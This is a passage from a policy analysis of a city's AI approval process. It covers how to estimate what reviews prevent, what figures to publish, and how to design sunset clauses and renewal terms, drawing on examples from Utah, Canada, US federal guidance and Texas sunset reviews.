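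Officials can still act on benefits they can't price. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes how the US Department of Transportation justified a rule on rear visibility in cars. The department argued that the usual value of about $9 million per life might be too low for very young children and didn't capture the lifelong anguish of parents who had run over their own child. This is a sensible way to decide, but a department could defend almost any review step by citing unpriced benefits, so someone has to explain why those benefits are large in the particular case.

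The objection is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose one badly flawed high-tier system would cost $20 million to fix. High-tier review would cover its cost if it prevented one such failure every 18 years. But in most years the record would list $1.08 million spent and no disaster avoided, just as it would if the reviews were useless.

There is also an opposite bias. Because reviewers classify the faults, they can make themselves look useful by counting corrected spelling as a fault or describing a minor problem as a near-catastrophe. Someone outside the review office should classify a sample of the faults.

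### Ways to estimate what review prevents

**Planted cases.** Suppose the process owner plants a serious flaw in 12 medium-tier test proposals a year, which takes 120 reviewer hours, and reviewers find nine. If they catch real faults at the same 75% rate, the 36 faults they fixed came from a total of about 48, and 12 got through. With only 12 tests, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so the number missed could be anywhere from two to 48. Some of the test proposals should be sound, since reviewers who object to everything would catch every planted flaw. (Researchers test automated approval gates in a similar way, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues among them.)

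The city can estimate p by giving the same files to a department's own testing team, without a reviewer, and counting how many of the nine flaws the team finds. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, so this method is better for comparing two checks than for estimating the catch rate of either.

**Comparing reviewed cases with lightly reviewed ones.** Dudley (2025) recommended designing regulations to make it possible to learn from them and evaluate them afterwards. The city could run the random comparison described earlier by introducing its pre-approved categories in half of the departments first. The comparison would account for faults that departments fix because they expect a review, which planted cases miss, but the numbers would again be small. If inspectors found two faulty tools among 60 reviewed ones and six among 60 unreviewed ones, chance alone would produce a gap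 at least that large about 27% of the time.

When reviewers find a fault, they write a near-miss record of whom it would have harmed, how many people a month, and who would probably have noticed it next. For the address fault, the record might be 21 claimants a month, with appeals exposing the pattern after two months. On that estimate, the review prevented 42 wrongly stopped payments, worth $37,800. If nobody would have noticed for a year, it prevented 252, worth $226,800. Writing these records makes reviewers state the most important assumption, how long the fault would have lasted, which a count of faults leaves out. The records are still guesses, and reviewers have an interest in making the numbers large, so the process owner should compare them with what happened when similar faults did get through.

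One team in the OECD's sludge audit programme used ranges instead of averages to estimate how long people who struggle to live independently might need to complete a form. The city could do the same for its whole calculation. If high-tier review costs between $0.8 million and $1.3 million, finds between 30 and 54 real faults, and p is between 50% and 80%, the break-even harm lies between about $30,000 and $217,000. Harm from the address fault would pass the lower figure in under two months and the upper one in just under a year. A budget committee may find so wide a range unsatisfying, but a single figure of $100,000 would overstate how precisely the city knows the break-even harm.

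Planted cases and near-miss records seem most worth the effort, because they cost little and the city can start them at once. The city cannot use any of these methods to find out whether high-tier review prevents a disaster every 18 years. It can therefore reasonably use the record to decide to remove a particular question, test or repeat review that finds nothing new, but the record is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on high-tier review overall.

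### What to publish

Published figures on AI review often leave out what readers need to judge the reviews. Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 product reviews in a year, but that count doesn't show how long a typical review took or how many proposals failed. US agencies must publish AI inventories, waiver summaries and a justification for each decision that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact. If they have no waivers or decisions of this kind, the Office of Management and Budget requires them to say so. An agency could publish all of this without giving its median decision time, the number of refusals or the cost of its reviews.

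Medical research offers a better model for reporting review times. Barnett and colleagues proposed a national web page listing every ethics body's review times, with shared definitions of when a review starts and ends. They point to England's Health Research Authority, which publishes application numbers and turnaround times. Timing figures should also cover every case. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 approved clinical trials at five University of California campuses. That suits a study of approval times, but a city that reported only approvals would leave out proposals whose departments gave up waiting.

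For each tier, the city should publish:

- proposals received, approved, approved with conditions, refused, withdrawn and still open
- the median and 90th-percentile time to a decision, including pauses, and the age of the oldest open case
- reviewer hours, applicant hours and outside fees
- faults fixed, by type, with a few short descriptions
- severity 1 and 2 incidents in approved systems
- the share of planted flaws that reviewers found, with the number planted

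It should keep the dates of planted cases secret. It shouldn't publish how many cases each reviewer refuses, because that would push reviewers to meet a quota instead of judging each case. With only three high-tier cases a month, quarterly or yearly figures will be more informative than monthly ones.

Any estimate in dollars should come with its inputs, so that readers can check it. Sunstein put the benefit of a US programme for faster airport screening at more than $1 billion a year, and he showed every step, so readers can find the error. He assumed that five million people used the programme four times a year and saved 20 minutes each time. That comes to 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, but he gave it as 400 million hours. At his rate of $27 an hour, the benefit is $180 million a year.

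## Sunset clauses for approvals, rules and the review body itself

A cost record can show that a required test has found nothing new for two years, but nobody has to act on it. A sunset clause forces a decision. The city can attach one to a system's approval, a waiver, a review requirement or the review body itself:

| What expires | What ends | Who must act | Evidence for renewal | If nobody acts |
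|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the fraud score | Permission to run it | The head of the fraud unit applies and the director of benefits signs | Recent error rates, appeals, incidents and changes | The score stops |
| Waiver | Permission to skip a requirement | Chief AI officer | Proof that the original reason still holds | The requirement applies again |
| Requirement, such as an independent test | The duty to do the test | The chief AI officer proposes and the city manager decides | Faults that only this test found, and what it cost | A safeguard disappears, unless the clause prevents it |
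| Review body | Its power to approve and refuse | City council | An outside evaluation | Depends on the wording |

Forgetting to renew a requirement is more dangerous than forgetting to renew an approval or a waiver. A system stops when its approval lapses, and a safeguard returns when its waiver lapses, but a lapsed requirement removes a safeguard. If the requirement for an independent test lapsed because the chief AI officer was on leave, the next fraud score could launch untested without anyone deciding to allow it. A high-tier requirement should therefore stay in force after its expiry date, and the overdue decision should move up to the city council. A question on the low-tier form can lapse.

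If the review body expires while departments still need its approval, they won't be able to launch anything, but if the approval requirement expires too, they can launch whatever they like. The city has to decide whether to end the requirement along with the body when it writes the sunset clause.

### Time limits on exceptions

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) is a good model for temporary permissions. It lets a company sign an agreement to deploy an AI product despite a state law that might otherwise prevent the deployment. The first agreement lasts at most 12 months. To get another 12, the company must ask at least 30 days before the agreement expires, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must answer before that expiry date. The office can grant two extensions, so the exception lasts no more than three years. After that,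 the company must comply with the law or persuade the legislature to change it.

The law doesn't cover cases where a company asks on time and gets no answer. The company's agreement would presumably end, even though the office caused the delay. The city could give such companies one automatic extension of 20 working days.

The Office of Management and Budget's M-25-21 has a larger gap because it doesn't state what happens if an agency's Chief AI Officer misses a waiver's yearly certification. An agency could argue that the waiver continues, while a critic could argue that it has lapsed and that the agency must stop using the system until it meets the waived requirement. Waivers were rare in 2026, so the gap has probably done little harm yet. The city can avoid it by writing that a waiver ends after 12 months unless the chief AI officer renews it, at most twice.

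### Canada's review that was always under way

Canada's directive on automated decisions has a review date but no expiry date. If nobody does the review, the rules stay in force. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the original clause, in force from April 2019, provided for an automatic review every six months. That would have meant eight reviews by April 2023, but officials completed three.

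Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explain why the schedule failed in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They worked on the policy team and wrote the report for a consultation, so it isn't the government's official view. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then the use of AI in government had changed. The team usually had one or two reviews under way, which left less time to help departments follow the rules. Departments also couldn't plan around requirements that might change twice a year. The reviewers had little to learn from, because departments had published only five impact assessments by then.

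The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced that the government had adopted the team's proposal to review the directive every two years, with extra reviews whenever the country's Chief Information Officer asks. The next amendments came in June 2025, 26 months after the previous ones.

The Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* argues that review duties without an expiry "often lack teeth". Canada's missed review dates support this. But the reviews that did happen led to changes. The third extended the rules to decisions about federal employees, such as hiring, and made departments publish their impact assessments before launch. And if the directive had expired every six months unless officials finished updating it, an 18-month amendment process would have left Canada without the rules for a year.

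### Bodies and budgets with an end date

The Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates AI use across US agencies, ends on 3 April 2030, five years after M-25-21 was issued, unless the director of the Office of Management and Budget extends it. The director doesn't have to provide evidence for an extension. The director or a colleague also chairs the council, so the same office runs it and decides whether to keep it. If the council ended, agencies would lose a useful meeting but would still have to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036.

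Utah's AI office has a stricter end date. Its chapter of state law took effect in May 2024 and was due for repeal a year later. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the repeal to 1 July 2027, and the office will close then unless legislators act. But a company that signed an agreement in May 2026 and got both extensions could keep its exception until May 2029, nearly two years after the office meant to audit it had closed. Any sunset clause for a review body should name who takes over the approvals still in force.

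Renewal can take a lot of work, as the fees that fund US drug reviews show. Congress authorises these fees for five years at a time, and the current period ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. The agency held its first public meeting on the next period in July 2025, finished technical talks with the industry by May 2026 and published a proposal that August. The public could comment until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress still has to pass a law to renew the fees. This renewal takes up 26 months of a 60-month period, counting from the first meeting to the end of the current period.

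RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter* reports that the goals for reviewing new drugs are unchanged. This could mean that the goals still work, or that nobody wanted to reopen them.

If Congress misses the deadline, companies will still need approval to sell new drugs, but the FDA will lose the authority to collect the fees. About half of the agency's budget comes from user fees, and most of the fee programmes need renewal by the same day, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. A lapse would therefore keep the review requirement but take away much of the money for reviewers, which would probably create a queue of applications.

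### What US state sunset laws achieved

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that answered had tried sunset reviews, and half of those 32 had stopped. South Carolina ended its sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than it gained by closing programmes.

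Texas kept its system. State law gives most agencies an end date, usually 12 years away, and the legislature must pass a bill to keep them. Before each date, the agency writes an evaluation of itself, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's staff investigate independently and publish recommendations. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing and votes on what to propose. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) gives these results since 1977:

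| Result | Number | Share of 603 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7% |
| Merged, or abolished with their work moved elsewhere | 54 | 9% |
| Neither | 507 | 84% |

The legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, so many of the surviving agencies must have changed, and the 507 reviews shouldn't be called failures. Some of the agencies could not have been abolished. In the latest two-year cycle, nine of the 12 bodies under review weren't subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025).

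The commission also reports savings and extra revenue of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on it. That implies a budget of about $65 million over 40 years, or at least $107,000 a review, without counting the agencies' own time. The savings figure is less certain than it looks. The 2025 session added about $135 million, but this is a forecast by the commission's own staff for the next five years, and all of it comes from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster.

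Waller's *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* found that states with sunset programmes spent less and provided more services. The gain seemed to come much more from legislators watching officials closely than from closing obsolete agencies. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* found the most consistent gains from sunsets on agencies, though how large the gains were and how long they lasted varied by state. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all 50 states and concluded that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review did.

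States choose whether to adopt these laws, and those that do may already be keener to cut spending. Lower costs and fewer rules are also the wrong outcomes for judging an AI review body. A city that let its independent test lapse would have both, but the next fraud score might stop honest claimants' payments. The state evidence is decent support for the idea that a credible end date makes people examine an institution, but it doesn't show that the people the institution protects end up safer.

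### Renewal as a habit, and renewal as a bargain

The most common objection to sunset clauses is that renewal becomes a habit. The head of the fraud unit could copy last year's form, and the director could sign it in a minute. One defence is to require evidence that can't be copied from last year, such as an output audit from the past three months, and another is to have an outsider collect it. In Maryland, the legislature's research staff review regulatory agencies and must report on complaints and their outcomes, enforcement, and six years of income and spending, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Legislative Sunset Review Provisions*. Texas lets anyone comment confidentially before the staff report comes out. The city could give its investigators the same chance, since they know whether they read every file.

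An outside evaluator costs money and can misunderstand how the work is done, but the city should pay for one when the whole review body comes up for renewal. For the fraud score, a case reviewer who didn't do the original review is enough.

Expiry dates also give interested parties a regular chance to bargain. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favors smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government because the legislature has to pass some version of them. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) treats the bargaining as part of the purpose, since the threat of expiry gives legislators influence over agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor. *Agency Heads’ Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA*, a survey, suggests that agencies with more influence and public support resist change more easily.

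In the city, a powerful department could offer to support the review body's renewal in exchange for a weaker rule on appeals. If renewal and rule changes were voted on separately, members could still make this trade, but it would be harder to hide because the public could see what each vote did. Utah did something similar in 2025, when one bill changed only the end date and another revised the disclosure rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes.

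### Lost staff and accidental lapses

An end date can also make it harder to hire and keep skilled staff. A benefits specialist may not take a job that might disappear in ten months, and an experienced reviewer may leave before the council votes. The FCA found that firms with longer-standing governance had fewer failed changes, which is another reason not to start again too often. The best protection is for the council to vote early, perhaps six months before the end date, so that staff know whether their jobs will continue and have time to hand over the files if the body closes.

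Legislatures tend to leave renewals late, which creates a real risk of accidental lapses. The US Senate was still dealing with the drug-fee renewal on 28 September 2022, two days before the old authority ran out (Congressional Record, 2022). The Texas Legislature has avoided some deadlines by postponing them, for example by moving the Higher Education Coordinating Board's date from 2025 to 2029. Postponement prevents an accidental lapse, but people stop worrying about a deadline if it is always postponed.

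A wind-down period limits the damage when a body lapses. An abolished Texas agency can continue for up to a year, and a terminated agency in Washington State can continue until 30 June of the following year, according to the state legislature's *Final Bill Report*. A legislature can also close a body but keep its work going, as Texas did with its lottery. In 2025 the Texas legislature declined to pass the Lottery Commission's sunset bill, so the commission was abolished that September. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new end date in 2029.

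An AI system needs much less time than an agency, because the investigators only have to go back to their old checklist. The city could use these terms:

| Tier | Approval lasts | Reviewer hours per renewal | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 years | 0; the owner confirms a short description | IT staff warn the users and switch the tool off 40 working days later |
| Medium | 2 years | 2 | The tool takes no new cases and stops after 20 working days |
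| High | 1 year, then 2 years at a time if there has been no serious incident | 15 | The system stops on the date |

For high-tier systems, the wind-down should come before the end date. If the director has to decide on the fraud score 20 working days before that date, investigators can use those days to prepare the checklist. If a sudden stop could endanger someone, the city manager should be able to grant one written extension of 20 working days.

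### The work that renewals create

The renewal workload grows as each year's approvals add to those from earlier years. At a 90% approval rate, the city approves about 32 high-tier and 130 medium-tier systems a year. Under the terms above, if the city retires no systems, renewals would take about 40 reviewer hours a month in the second year, 62 in the third, 103 in the fourth and 124 in the fifth.

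Audits and planted test cases already use about 45 of the city's 55 spare hours a month. Pre-approved categories, reuse and AI-assisted reading could save another 96 hours, which would leave about 106 for renewals. That is enough until the fifth year, when the city will need more reviewers or fewer systems. The renewal form is a good place to ask a department whether it still uses the tool.

End dates also have to be spread out. If the city had 60 older high-tier systems and gave them all the same end date, renewing them would take 900 hours at once. Basing each end date on the system's own approval date avoids most of this. Texas, which has 134 bodies on its schedule, spreads them over six cycles but groups related ones together. Most of its health licensing boards come up for review in 2033, so the staff can see where they duplicate each other. The city could likewise renew tools from the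 same vendor in the same month, unless that vendor supplies half the inventory.

### How often to redesign the process

An executive at FinCo told van der Meulen and colleagues that governance built for technologies with 50-year lives doesn't work when the technology transforms every 18 months. This is a fair argument against leaving the tiering questions unchanged for a decade. A form written in 2023 might not include a question about whether a tool can send emails or spend money by itself.

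But the whole process doesn't need to change every 18 months. Departments need time to adapt. When Canada amended its directive in 2023, it gave existing systems a year to meet the new measures. If the rules had changed every six months, those systems would never have caught up. Frequent changes also make it hard to learn whether a rule works. The city audits 59 low-tier approvals a year, so after six months it would have about 30. Even if it found no faults in those 30, it could only conclude that a fault rate above roughly 10% was unlikely. If the city then rewrote the questions, it would have to start counting again.

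A full redesign every two years seems about right. The city can correct a confusing question at any time, and it can set a temporary rule for a new type of AI that expires at the next redesign unless the city adopts it. One highly regulated organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied merged committees and retired some as it learned what worked, instead of replacing everything at once.

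Some problems can't wait two years, so the city also needs triggers based on data:

| Signal | Trigger | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decisions | A tier misses its service level three months in a row | Reviewer hours and pre-approved categories |
| Shadow AI | Network logs show staff use of unapproved tools up by half in six months | The low-tier route |
| Wrong tiers | Three or more faults in the year's 59 audits | Tiering questions |
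| Missed flaws | Reviewers miss six or more of the year's 12 planted flaws | Training and time per case |
| Repeated incidents | Two severity 1 incidents in a year from a cause that reviews don't cover | The review checklist |
| New kinds of AI | One proposal in five in a quarter does something the form doesn't ask about | Tiering questions and conditions |

The first two signals point to too much review, and most of the others to too little.

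Some of these triggers will go off by chance. If reviewers normally catch 75% of planted flaws, they will miss six or more of 12, enough to set off the trigger, in about one year in 18. If their true rate falls to 50%, the trigger has only a 61% chance of going off that year. If each of the six triggers had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the city would get at least one false alarm in about a quarter of years.

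A trigger should therefore start a short investigation rather than a redesign. The process owner gets 20 working days to propose a change or publish a reason for not making one. After any large change, the city should wait six months before making another to the same part of the process, unless people are being harmed.

### An end date for the city's review body

The city should give the review body a five-year term, which is long enough for two redesigns and some evidence on whether they helped. A reviewer from another city or the city's internal auditor could begin evaluating the body 18 months before the term ends and publish the evaluation six months later. The evaluator would use the cost record, the audits and the planted cases, and should interview departments that withdrew proposals and claimants who appealed.

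The council then has six months to vote, which leaves staff another six months before the end date. The council can renew the body, merge it with another office or close it. If it closes the body, it must name who will renew live approvals, hear appeals and order pauses.

If the council doesn't vote, the default should differ by tier. Low-tier proposals no longer get individual review, and departments only have to register those tools. For medium- and high-tier systems, the rules stay in force and the city manager's office takes over the review body's work, borrowing its reviewers, until the council decides. No new high-tier system can launch in the meantime. This would give the departments waiting to launch one a reason to push for a vote, and they are the most likely to get it back on the council's agenda.
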